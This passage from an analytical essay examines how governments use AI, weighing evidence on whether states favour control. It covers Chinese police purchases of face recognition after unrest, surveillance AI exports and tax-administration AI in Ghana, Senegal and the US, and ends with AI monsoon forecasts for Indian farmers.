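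The OECD also compares its cases with two larger collections. In a European Union database of nearly 1,500 uses, the leading functions are general public services, economic affairs, and public order and safety. In a database of about 700 systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, the largest activity is "enforcement", a category that includes registering and notarising data as well as predictive enforcement. Software that certifies a land title might be in it. The enforcement figure looks like the best support so far for the share claim, but someone would have to reread the entries before drawing any conclusion.

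It is also hard to tell much from European spending figures about what governments use AI for. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion in AI contracts across European countries between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom. Many of these are framework agreements, for which governments publish the maximum value instead of what they spend, so we can't compare them directly with the American commitments. In 2024, 63 percent of the money came from buyers classed as government bodies and public authorities, a category that could include both a police force and a weather service.

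### A procedure for counting

The following steps should work for any government that publishes a register or its contracts.

1. Decide which public bodies, years and stages to include. Use deployed systems to find out what a government does now, and add pilots and solicitations to find out what it wants.
2. Merge duplicates, and write down which bodies are exempt or missing.
3. Read the description of each system and classify it by what officials do to a person with its output. In the American inventory, the most useful fields are the problem the AI should solve and the outputs it produces. Ask a second person to classify a sample independently.
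4. Give military systems and research grants their own rows.
5. Calculate the control share with all the unclear entries left out, then with all of them counted as control. Work out how many hidden systems it would take to push the share above half, and ask whether that number is believable.
6. Repeat the calculation for high-stakes systems and for committed money, and publish the results side by side. Averaging them would produce a number that doesn't measure anything.

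Miscounting is easy even with a good method. AI Analytics points out that searching the American file for "high-impact" also returns the 110 entries that officials decided were not high-impact. According to Brookings, some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, occasionally several times, while others didn't list them at all. Adding together several years of inventories counts a system once for every year it remains in use. Counts of Chinese police contracts have a similar problem, since one surveillance network can involve many contracts for cameras, software and repairs.

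The most serious mistake is to treat a low share as proof that a government has no bias toward control. If the Justice Department bought a thousand more chatbots, law enforcement's share of the inventory would fall by about a fifth without any reduction in surveillance. Counts also don't show why officials bought the control systems they have.

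## Testing whether control is the motive: evidence from China

A city that buys face recognition might want to catch thieves, find lost children or identify people at a demonstration. The contract can look the same in each case, because the police need cameras, a database of faces and matching software for all three. Officials' stated reasons are also weak evidence of motive, since few would write down that they fear their own residents.

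We can learn more about motive from when police buy AI systems. Suppose the police in two similar cities each buy two systems a quarter. After a wave of protests in one city, its police buy five in a quarter, while the other city's police still buy two. A price cut or a national campaign should have affected both cities, so the protests are the most likely reason for the extra three.

The timing of a purchase shows what triggered it, but not everything the buyer wanted. A mayor who hopes to prevent injuries in the next riot and one who hopes to arrest the organisers would both buy after a protest. A government that is always afraid of its citizens might buy at a steady rate, so the timing of its purchases would show no pattern.

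### Police purchases after unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues used timing to study why Chinese police buy face recognition. They collected 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019, and picked out those won by 7,837 firms that make face-recognition AI. They separated contracts with police and other security bodies from contracts with hospitals, schools and state banks. In one 2018 contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

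Beraja and colleagues measured unrest using a database built by software that extracts events from news reports. In it they found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Censorship could distort such a list, but they argue that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone. They got similar results for all three kinds of event, even though some are more politically sensitive than others.

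We shouldn't use the contracts to test the share claim until someone reconciles the published totals. The text of the study gives 28,023 public-security contracts and 6,557 others, while the averages in its summary table imply about 13,800 and 18,700. Beraja and colleagues left provincial and central contracts out of their main analysis, which could explain the lower public-security figure but not the higher figure for other contracts. Even a reconciled ratio would cover only face-recognition firms, so it would miss most office software.

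The main test relates unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area between a province and a county, to police purchases there three months later:

police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, such as one city always having both more protests and more cameras. The quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country at once. The regression also controls for economic output, population, government revenue and earlier AI purchases. β then measures the extent to which a prefecture buys more than usual after more unrest than usual.

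Beraja and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in police AI purchases. A standard deviation describes how far values typically lie from their average. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, rose sharply in the following quarter and then fell back. If police had already been expanding their systems for some other reason, we would expect a larger rise beforehand.

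The effect is real but fairly small. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so local unrest directly accounts for at most about 4 percent of the variation in purchases. The rest has other causes, which could include crime, persuasive vendors or central policy. Control could still be a major motive, because if Beijing told every police force to prepare for protests, the quarter effect would absorb the resulting purchases and β would not reflect them.

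### Using the weather

Something else could still cause both unrest and purchases. A factory closure, for example, might lead workers to protest and also increase theft, and the police might buy cameras because of the theft. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that arose partly by chance.

Weather can keep protesters at home, or cause hardship that brings them out. The effect should be larger when people elsewhere are already protesting, so Beraja and colleagues combined 18 weather measures with a record of whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. They used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The best predictor was thunder combined with unrest elsewhere. They then estimated how purchases responded to the part of local unrest that the selected combinations predicted.

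By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised police AI purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the ordinary estimate. But I would not treat this higher range as the best figure.

The procedure splits the data at random, and the published range comes from one set of splits. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 different random starting points, the middle estimate was 0.241, slightly above the ordinary estimate.

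The method also assumes that weather affects purchases only by affecting unrest. This could be wrong if, for example, storms damage cameras, leading to new purchases. Such effects are less likely because Beraja and colleagues found that weather by itself, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

Together, the two methods provide good evidence that unrest leads Chinese police to buy more AI. Purchases also rose after demands, which can be as mild as a request for material aid, so the police weren't responding only to violence. That fits fear of citizens better than fear of crime, though the analysis doesn't control for crime rates. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the political motive rather than observe it.

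The police's later purchases and hiring suggest that they took the systems seriously. They bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, and a year after buying AI they were hiring fewer officers, with a larger share in desk jobs. The fall in hiring also supports one step of the selectorate argument, that surveillance can replace some of the people a ruler depends on.

### Did the systems reduce unrest?

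Beraja and colleagues tested if weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect on unrest in prefectures that already owned more police AI. Simply comparing unrest in places with and without police AI would be misleading, because police buy it where unrest is common.

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

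This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases because the amount of AI a prefecture owns, unlike the weather, isn't random. Police may have recruited informers or tightened censorship at the same time as they acquired AI. Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring, past unrest and local leaders' career prospects didn't explain the result.

Less unrest also doesn't always benefit the public. Preventing a riot makes residents safer, but deterring workers from demanding unpaid wages takes away one way for them to get paid. The study doesn't weigh these effects against each other or against the cost. It therefore supports the part of the bias claim about what governments want, but not the part that says they buy too much.

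### Police contracts and commercial software

Beraja and colleagues found that firms produced more software for commercial customers after winning police contracts, which suggests that control does not necessarily crowd out other uses of AI. They looked at firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6 percent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops.

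The likely reason is that a firm working for the police may get access to video from street cameras, and can use what its software learns from that video in other products. Police contracts also seem to have helped firms more than contracts with hospitals or schools in places with as much unrest. Adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract shrinks that difference from about 10 products to four, and it is no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues think the adjustment removes too much of the difference, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm.

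Firms without contracts suffered no detectable losses, and firms with police contracts became more likely to export. These findings count against a simple trade-off between control and innovation, in which everyone else loses whenever an engineer works for the police.

The study by Beraja and colleagues doesn't rule out the possibility that police demand drew engineers away from other work, such as crop forecasting. Every firm in the study makes face recognition, so the data wouldn't show such a shift, as Beraja and colleagues acknowledge. The study also has two smaller limitations. It counts software registrations, which reveal little about quality, and the program that sorted products by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time.

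### Surveillance and public spending

The closest test of displacement looks at public spending instead of software. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu (2020) describes a dictator who doesn't know which citizens are determined opponents, because people hide their views from a government that might punish them. The dictator therefore spends on welfare and other benefits for everyone, hoping that moderates won't join a revolt. Surveillance lets the dictator find and detain the opponents individually, which costs less. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more arrests and less spending on the public.

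Xu tested this with China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and train stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to present a complaint, the system could alert the local police, who would stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves that ended in 2012.

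Xu compared how counties that got each system early changed with how the other counties changed. For example, if security spending grew by 30 percent in the early counties and 20 percent in the others, the estimated effect of surveillance would be 10 percentage points. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed similarly, and their spending did move roughly in parallel before the first phase was complete.

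The first phase raised security spending, and Xu puts the increase between 3.6 and 11.6 percent. The lower figure comes from a method that allows for the possibility that places with more repression also adopted surveillance earlier. In the camera pilots, detentions of political activists rose by about 0.1 per county each year, from an average of 0.13. The result held without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where such detentions are most common.

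Welfare and agricultural spending still rose in counties that adopted surveillance early, but more slowly than in other counties. Xu estimates that the average county with the system spent about 31 million yuan less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture than it would have without it, and about 29 million more on security. Xu found no clear effect on education spending.

The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the system took little from county budgets. The slower growth in public spending therefore suggests that surveillance can displace other spending by changing what local leaders need to do to stay secure. Xu also argues that the extra policing can't fully explain the slowdown, because the slowdown was larger than the rise in security spending. But the margins of error are wide, and the two amounts could be equal.

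The evidence has other limits. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the early prefectures completed the first phase. Xu identified those prefectures from awards for excellent work on the project, so their police may have been unusually capable or ambitious. Grain output in the camera pilot counties was also 4.7 percent lower than expected, and street cameras seem unlikely to explain all of that gap. Xu adjusted for land area, population and industry, but the pilot counties may still have been turning farmland into towns faster than the others.

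Research on internet use points the other way. Youngjoon Lee, in *Strategic fiscal spending*, studied China's 31 provinces from 2006 to 2019 and found that where more people used the internet, strikes and lawsuits led to higher spending on welfare, health, education and housing. The two findings are compatible because internet access helps citizens find others with the same complaint, which makes ignoring them riskier, while police surveillance helps officials find the organisers. Xu's argument is about increasing surveillance while internet use stays the same. A government facing unrest can spend on both surveillance and public services, and the balance may depend on whether citizens or the police gain more from new technology.

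Xu's study is still the best evidence here that control displaces other things governments do for people. But the spending that grew more slowly was on ordinary welfare and farming, not on AI for farmers, and much of the surveillance consisted of databases and identity checks.

### Who buys surveillance AI abroad?

China is an unusually well-documented autocracy, but one country can't show whether autocracies buy more surveillance than democracies. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Steven Feldstein found that democracies buy AI surveillance too. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) started from Feldstein's sources and searched company websites and news reports for more. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with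 215.

The table gives the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

| Exporter | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies made more than twice as many surveillance AI deals as autocracies and weak democracies, partly because they tend to be richer. Beraja and colleagues nevertheless describe autocracies and weak democracies as more likely to import surveillance AI, because they are comparing it with imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. Once we allow for distance and the size of each economy, the less democratic countries are about as likely as strong democracies to import surveillance AI, but less likely to import the other technologies. Surveillance AI is therefore a larger share of their advanced technology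 imports, which is some evidence of a preference for control.

China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, after accounting for the pattern of its other technology exports. Chinese aid to the buyers doesn't explain the difference. American exports showed no such difference.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years with more unrest, but not more likely to import other advanced technology. Strong democracies didn't show this pattern. This matches the results from Chinese police forces, and it makes it less convincing that vendors' sales efforts alone explain the imports, since those efforts shouldn't depend on protests. The imports also coincided with declines in the quality of elections and other institutions, but a government that is cracking down might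 buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time, without one causing the other.

The deals are an imperfect measure of government purchases. Some buyers were private companies, and the researchers found prices for only about 5 percent of deals. Companies may also be less willing to announce sales to unpopular governments, although excluding American exports from the comparison made little difference.

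### Language models since 2025

All these studies concern an earlier generation of AI, such as face recognition, which does one narrow job. A language model can summarise a police file, answer a question about pensions or draft a speech, so the motive for buying one is even harder to infer from the contract.

For example, the Xiamen City Data Administration's *List of Artificial Intelligence Application Scenario Opportunities* (2025) invited companies to meet 110 needs from city and district offices, many of which called for large models. Most of the needs involve paperwork and public services, such as checking applications, helping teachers mark homework and answering questions about residence permits.

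The city's police made eight of the requests. Seven were for tasks such as handling emergency calls, translation and supplies, and one was for monitoring the coast. The most obvious control use came from an urban-management office in Huli District, which wanted to combine police, transport and community data to predict the movements of "persons of concern" and generate surveillance plans for them. The same office also asked for a system to manage public toilets. Sorting the requests by department would have wrongly counted most of the police requests as control and missed the Huli surveillance request.

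Xiamen's petition bureau, which receives residents' complaints, asked for software that would read petitions, identify the petitioner's emotional state and draft a reply. The software would serve an administrative purpose if staff used it to answer distressed people sooner, but it would serve control if they used it to decide whom the police should watch. A few requests were closer to decentralised use, such as one from Huli's justice bureau for a tool that would answer residents' legal questions and draft contracts and complaints for them.

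These requests show that Chinese officials want language models for much more than control, although they are not purchases and a city has reason to leave its most sensitive projects off a public list. Shenzhen's Longgang district gave all its departments access to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and has launched 34 government AI applications since 2024, according to the state-run Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work*. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) don't recommend particular models or suppliers for government, so finding out what each office has chosen requires local records.

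Researchers who look specifically for control find many examples of it. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian security think tank ASPI, draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It describes Chinese authorities using language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Chinese companies also sell cameras that let police search footage with a written description. That could matter more than a small improvement in face matching, because the time it takes to watch footage has limited how much of it police can use.

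At a conference reported in The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, a former senior police official called the security industry "one of the most successful sectors" in carrying out the government's policy of spreading AI through the economy. Companies at such a conference are trying to sell their products, so this is better evidence of ambition than of working systems.

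The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes police using DeepSeek to analyse video and combine case data. But it reports that most of these projects are pilots and that police mainly use the model for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Its source for the claim about basic tasks is a 2024 book, which is too early to be good evidence of how police used DeepSeek in 2025. The dozens of tenders it found are for the military, not the police, and the Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters could not verify all of them.

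None of these sources tests whether police buy language models in response to unrest. Someone could repeat the *AI-tocracy* test with contracts from 2025 and 2026, ideally comparing police orders with orders from schools and clinics in the same prefecture. If unrest raised only police orders, that would point to control, while a rise in all of them would suggest local officials were also trying to deal with the complaints behind the unrest.

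## Judging AI used to collect taxes

A tax office's goal is to raise money, so its AI should be easier to judge than police cameras, whose purpose researchers have to infer. But agencies can aim to increase the tax they assess, the tax they collect, or the amount left after paying for the work, and these goals may lead them to investigate quite different people. Tax AI also gives the state a clearer view of people, and officials can reuse the records for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement.

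### What tax agencies use AI for

A value-added tax gives the tax office two reports of the same sale. The seller owes tax on it, and a business customer can usually claim that tax back. If the seller reports a sale of 800 and the customer reports 1,000, at least one of them is wrong. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Ugandan returns that compared each pair of trading firms month by month. In 79 percent of comparisons, the two firms reported different amounts and the tax authority had not noticed.

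Finding such mismatches requires only a shared taxpayer number and an ordinary database. Machine learning helps when names are misspelt or records are on paper, and it can rank the mismatches so that staff start with the most suspicious. An OECD official said in June 2026 that AI had cut the time some authorities spend tracking unpaid value-added tax from nine months to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026). The authorities still have to collect the tax after they find it.

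Other systems look for undeclared property. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, the French tax authority compares aerial photographs with owners' declarations, and Greece uses satellite images to find undeclared swimming pools. Pools are a rough sign of wealth, like the doors and windows that France once taxed. French officials review each suspected case before acting on it.

Tax agencies choose whom to audit by scoring returns with models trained on past audits. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, an official usually reviews the score and decides whether to go ahead with the audit.

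Answering taxpayers' questions is an administrative use of AI, even when a tax office does it. South Korea's tax service launched an AI telephone helpline in 2024 and answered 98 percent of calls that year, up from 26 percent the year before, according to OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025). A voice assistant handled about three-quarters of them. In Britain, 62 percent of conversations with the tax office's digital assistant in 2024 never went to a human adviser, as Mittra and colleagues report. These figures don't show whether the answers were correct, and some of the British users may have given up.

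### Finding owners in Ghana

Better evidence on revenue comes from property tax, because researchers have varied the technology at random. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, worked with the municipality of Madina in Ghana, where collectors deliver paper bills by hand and take most payments in cash. In the average Ghanaian district, only 27 percent of properties have a number on a named street. A bill might give the location as "opposite" a certain school, so the collector has to search from there.

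In 2021 each of Madina's 56 collectors received about 145 bills and had six weeks to deliver them and collect the tax. Half of the collectors, chosen at random, also got a tablet with a map showing their position and each property assigned to them. Every collector earned an 8 percent commission.

Collectors with tablets delivered 27 percent more bills and collected 103 percent more tax. A map doesn't make anyone more willing to pay, so the larger rise in tax needs another explanation. Dzansi and colleagues argue that the collectors used the time they saved to visit owners more often, learned who had money to spare and who understood the tax, and then concentrated on those households. The collectors came to know their areas better, even though following a map might have been expected to make them lose touch with local conditions.

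The collectors may have used some of that knowledge for themselves. In areas without tablets, 14 percent of households thought it likely that collectors asked for unofficial payments or pocketed some of the tax. The tablets raised that share by about 12 percentage points. The survey asked what collectors in the area were likely to do, not whether the household had paid a bribe, so it measures suspicion as well as bribery. The estimated increase in bribes was much smaller than the increase in tax. The municipality doubled its collections, but residents of the tablet areas did not think any better of the government's honesty or services.

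Although the tablet did not use AI or even calculate a route, the experiment is relevant because AI that saves officials time could have similar effects, good and bad. It was a small trial in one fairly affluent municipality, and the gain in revenue doesn't account for the cost of building the digital map.

### Valuing homes in Senegal

After finding a property, a tax office still needs to estimate its value. In Dakar, most rental agreements are informal and owners rarely report sales, so officials used to value properties by judgement. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared this method with an algorithm during Senegal's first digital property census, which covered more than 41,600 properties in the experiment's 94 neighbourhoods. Officials continued to use their judgement in a randomly chosen half of the neighbourhoods. In the other half, an algorithm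 estimated values from satellite data and building features recorded by officials. The researchers also calculated the values that a simpler algorithm would have produced for those properties using only location and built area, both collected remotely.

They compared the results with professional valuations of 2,289 properties. The first algorithm cut the average error by 45 percent and the simpler one cut it by 56 percent. The simpler one did better because officials had recorded some building features incorrectly.

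The algorithms also changed who owed the tax. Senegalese law implies a tax of about 8.6 percent of annual rental value on the most expensive fifth of homes and 4.4 percent on the cheapest fifth. Under officials' valuations, the rate was only 1.7 percent on the expensive homes and 3.8 percent on the cheap ones, so the poorest owners owed more than twice the rate of the richest. The simpler algorithm raised the rate on expensive homes to 6.6 percent.

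The officials seem to have undervalued expensive homes out of ignorance and misplaced sympathy more than corruption. To test whether rich owners were bribing them, Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties in a setting where they had nothing to gain. The officials still undervalued expensive homes. They also valued the same property 31 percent lower when told that the owner was retired, although retired owners in Dakar were no poorer than others.

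But officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of homes. They did particularly well when they met the owner or when the home was rented, presumably because they could ask about the rent. A government that used the algorithm everywhere would lose this local knowledge where an excessive bill does the most harm. Knebelmann and colleagues recommend keeping officials' judgement for the cheapest fifth and using the simpler algorithm for the rest.

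The simpler algorithm raised the total tax assessed by 68 percent. That is not the same as tax collected, and before the census only about 9 percent of owners in these neighbourhoods paid. However, payments per franc spent on assessment rose from 8.5 to 35, probably in large part because software can value a house without a visit. Owners had no general objection to valuation by algorithm, but this finding is based partly on hypothetical tax bills. Wealthy owners might object more strongly to a real bill several times the old one, and in many countries leaders need their support.

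### Choosing whom to audit

Senegal has also tested an algorithm for choosing which firms and people to audit, with much worse results. Inspectors picked half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring formula picked the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports in its World Bank version that the formula's picks uncovered 47 percent less evasion than the inspectors' did. The version issued by the Centre for Economic Policy Research puts the shortfall at 89 percent. In both versions, inspectors carried out fewer of the formula's audits than of their own, and the formula's audits brought in less relative to their cost.

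The two Senegalese results probably differ because the designers had different data. The designers of the property algorithm had 4,916 professional valuations to work from, but there was no record of which firms were really evading tax, so the audit formula scored firms by rules that international experts consider good practice. The inspectors were also highly skilled, unlike many of the officials who valued houses. Before buying tax AI, a government should therefore ask which known cases the supplier will use to train and test it, and how well its own staff do on the same cases.

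Even a very accurate model needs a goal. Suppose a tax agency can audit either of two kinds of return:

| | Low-income return | High-income return |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the taxpayer owes more | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Amount owed, if any | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost of the audit | 200 | 5,000 |
| Average revenue per audit | 1,200 | 15,000 |
| Revenue per unit of cost | 6 | 3 |
| Average revenue per audit, minus cost | 1,000 | 10,000 |

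An agency will choose the low-income return if it wants most of its audits to find something, or if it wants the most revenue relative to what it spends. It will choose the high-income return if it wants each audit to bring in as much as possible after costs. All three goals sound reasonable, and a model could be perfectly accurate under any of them.

The best goal depends partly on what is scarce. With a budget of 5,000, the agency could audit one high-income return and expect to collect 15,000, or audit 25 low-income returns and expect to collect 30,000. On a fixed budget, auditing low-income returns raises more money, as long as there are enough of them. If the agency can get a larger budget, it should audit both kinds, since both bring in more than they cost. If it is short of auditors, and each can handle only a limited number of cases regardless of size, it should choose the high-income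 returns.

None of these calculations includes the cost to the taxpayer. Ten of the 25 low-income households would owe nothing but would still have to find documents, answer letters and perhaps wait for a refund. Suppose an audit costs a low-income taxpayer 400 in time and lost work, and a high-income taxpayer 1,000. Counting these costs reverses the ranking, because revenue per unit of total cost is then 2 for the low-income return and 2.5 for the high-income one.

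Black, Elzayn and colleagues found the same pattern in real American tax data when they compared ways of selecting returns for audit in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). When models predicted whether a return understated its tax, making them more flexible shifted audits from high-income to middle-income people. Models that predicted how much tax was missing shifted audits towards high-income people and raised more revenue. Focusing narrowly on revenue per dollar of audit cost shifted audits back towards people with lower incomes.

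The goal can also affect racial groups differently, even if the agency doesn't know anyone's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated taxpayers' race from their names and neighbourhoods and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. In simulations, choosing claimants by the total tax they had underreported did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Choosing them to avoid audits that find nothing, or to find only wrongly claimed credits, tended to raise those rates.

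These studies reconstruct or simulate ways of choosing audits, as Knebelmann and colleagues point out, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment in which an agency tries two methods side by side. But the IRS took the findings seriously. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own early work supported the conclusion about Black taxpayers. That September he said the IRS would substantially reduce audits by letter of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and the agency announced more scrutiny of wealthy people and large partnerships. Researchers would need to repeat the race estimates with audits from 2024 onwards to find out whether these changes narrowed the gap.

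### The IRS after the staff cuts

The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, compared with 10 on its first public list in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the early lists missed many existing systems. The agency had started about a third of the 126 before June 2022, so the true rise was closer to threefold than twelvefold.

Most AI at a tax agency isn't revenue AI in the strict sense. Only 43 of the 126 uses aim to improve tax compliance or detect fraud, while 59 are for internal efficiency, such as rewriting computer code from the 1960s, and 24 are for taxpayer services. Of the 49 systems already in operation, 18 are for compliance, 17 for services and 14 for efficiency. The IRS's chatbots and voice bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million a year earlier.

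In December 2024 the IRS published 49 AI uses, less than half of the 107 on its internal list, mainly because the rules let agencies withhold sensitive systems and some research. That gap is proportionally larger than the one at the immigration agency ICE. Systems outside police work also go unpublished, so correcting the federal inventory only for missing law-enforcement entries would exaggerate the share that is for control. But GAO also found several AI tools for building criminal cases that weren't even on the internal list, and those are closer to control than to ordinary tax collection.

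The benefits of the IRS's spending on AI are also hard to judge. Two of its units spent over $58 million on AI in the 2024 fiscal year, but more than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the system would benefit the agency. No single body was responsible for managing the agency's AI investments as a whole.

In 2025 the IRS's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and its procurement office lost over 40 percent of its staff. Congress has since taken back about two-thirds of the $79.4 billion it gave the agency in 2022. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns because there might be nobody to audit them. Fewer audits will also mean fewer known cases for training the next model, and a shortage of such cases was the weakness of Senegal's formula.

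A government that wanted AI mainly to extract more tax would be unlikely to do this. The IRS still plans to use more AI, and some officials hope it will make up for lost staff, but a list of suspicious returns brings in no money unless staff follow up on it. Leaders can also win support by enforcing taxes less, especially among people with the most to hide. That is consistent with selectorate theory but not with the simpler view that states always want to know more.

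### Why tax AI looks both common and rare

Across the 58 tax administrations in the OECD report, the share using AI rose from 9 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2023, and another 24 percent were preparing to use it. OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) puts the share at over 90 percent, which includes agencies still putting AI in place. Mittra and colleagues cite 48.5 percent, probably for a wider group of countries. All these figures are self-reported, and an agency with a single chatbot counts as using AI.

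Tax agencies most often use AI to detect evasion and fraud, according to the OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives*. Yet the OECD's review of 200 government AI projects found relatively few in tax administration. Both findings can be true because the first is based on a count of agencies and the second on a count of projects. Suppose ten countries each have one tax agency with two AI systems and fifty other offices with one system each. Every tax agency uses AI, but tax accounts for only 20 of the 520 systems, or about 4 percent.

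OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* adds that officials may no longer think of their older systems as AI, particularly in tax offices, which have used them for a long time. The official definition also changes. US agencies had to list all regression models, a basic statistical tool, as AI in 2023 but not in 2024. Secrecy probably matters too, since tax offices have good reason to hide their detection methods from evaders.

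Strict rules on tax data may limit particular projects, but they haven't kept tax offices from adopting AI. That supports the idea that offices adopt AI where they already have good records, whatever the purpose. Tax offices are not a clean test of this idea, though, because they also have the power to investigate people and a financial reason to do it. A better comparison would be a weather service, which also has excellent records but can't fine or arrest anyone.

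## Comparing control systems with the uses governments pass over

India's weather service comes close to that comparison. It can't punish anyone, but researchers used about 60 years of its rain-gauge readings to choose the AI models behind the 2025 monsoon forecast, so good records led to AI there too. But the OECD found that governments rarely give people and organizations outside government AI tools to use for their own purposes. That is evidence of a bias toward control only if such tools do a lot of good for their cost.

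### Who has the useful knowledge?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave a general reason to leave decisions to people outside government. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that decisions also require knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship has an empty hold this week. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision.

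Hayek's argument resembles Scott's point about metis, but Hayek also stressed that the person on the spot needs information from elsewhere. Prices supply some of it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without having to know why. But a farmer can't learn from prices when the rain will start, so a public forecast can provide information that the market doesn't.

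Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could let central decision-makers gather and use knowledge that only local people used to have. Software can learn a skilled worker's habits from recordings and process far more information than the staff of a head office can. Their example is Walmart, where central managers used live sales data to decide what each shop would stock.

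Their model compares central ownership with local ownership. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's effort, and α the share of that value the manager could produce without headquarters. With N similar managers, of whom headquarters can keep track of only K, central ownership is certain to be better if, for large N, roughly

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α)

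Suppose there are 1,000 farms, the ministry can keep track of 100, and each farmer could produce 80 percent of the value alone. Central ownership is certain to win only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by 18. If AI lets the ministry keep track of all 1,000 farms, the threshold falls to 1.8. Even then, coordination would have to make effort 80 percent more valuable, and one farmer's planting date has little effect on the farm next door. Farms that share an irrigation canal have more to gain from central direction.

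The model assumes that local knowledge can move to the centre. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects that some of it doesn't exist until someone makes a decision. A homeowner may not know how much fire insurance she wants until she has to choose, so a planner can't collect that information beforehand. AI might still predict her choice well, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the areas where people keep an advantage to shrink. But they are asking which arrangement produces the most value, and a government that knew everything about its farmers could still use that knowledge for something other than the farmers' welfare.

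AI can also move knowledge outwards from the centre. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters has expertise too, and that AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts that only a large chain could once afford. The monsoon forecast similarly gives farmers the results of advanced weather models.

### What the trials found

The 2025 forecast combined two AI models, from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with historical rainfall data. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested candidate models against the simple rule that the rains arrive on their average date. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in India's main monsoon region, most models' errors were about two days smaller than the rule's. Beyond 15 days, most individual models did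 no better than the rule, though some remained useful for about three weeks. The models also tended to be overconfident.

The 2025 season was a good test of the two AI models because the monsoon reached southern India early, then stalled for almost three weeks. Both models predicted the pause, and farmers received no other forecast of it, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). A farmer who had sown early after hearing that the monsoon had reached the south could have lost the seed.

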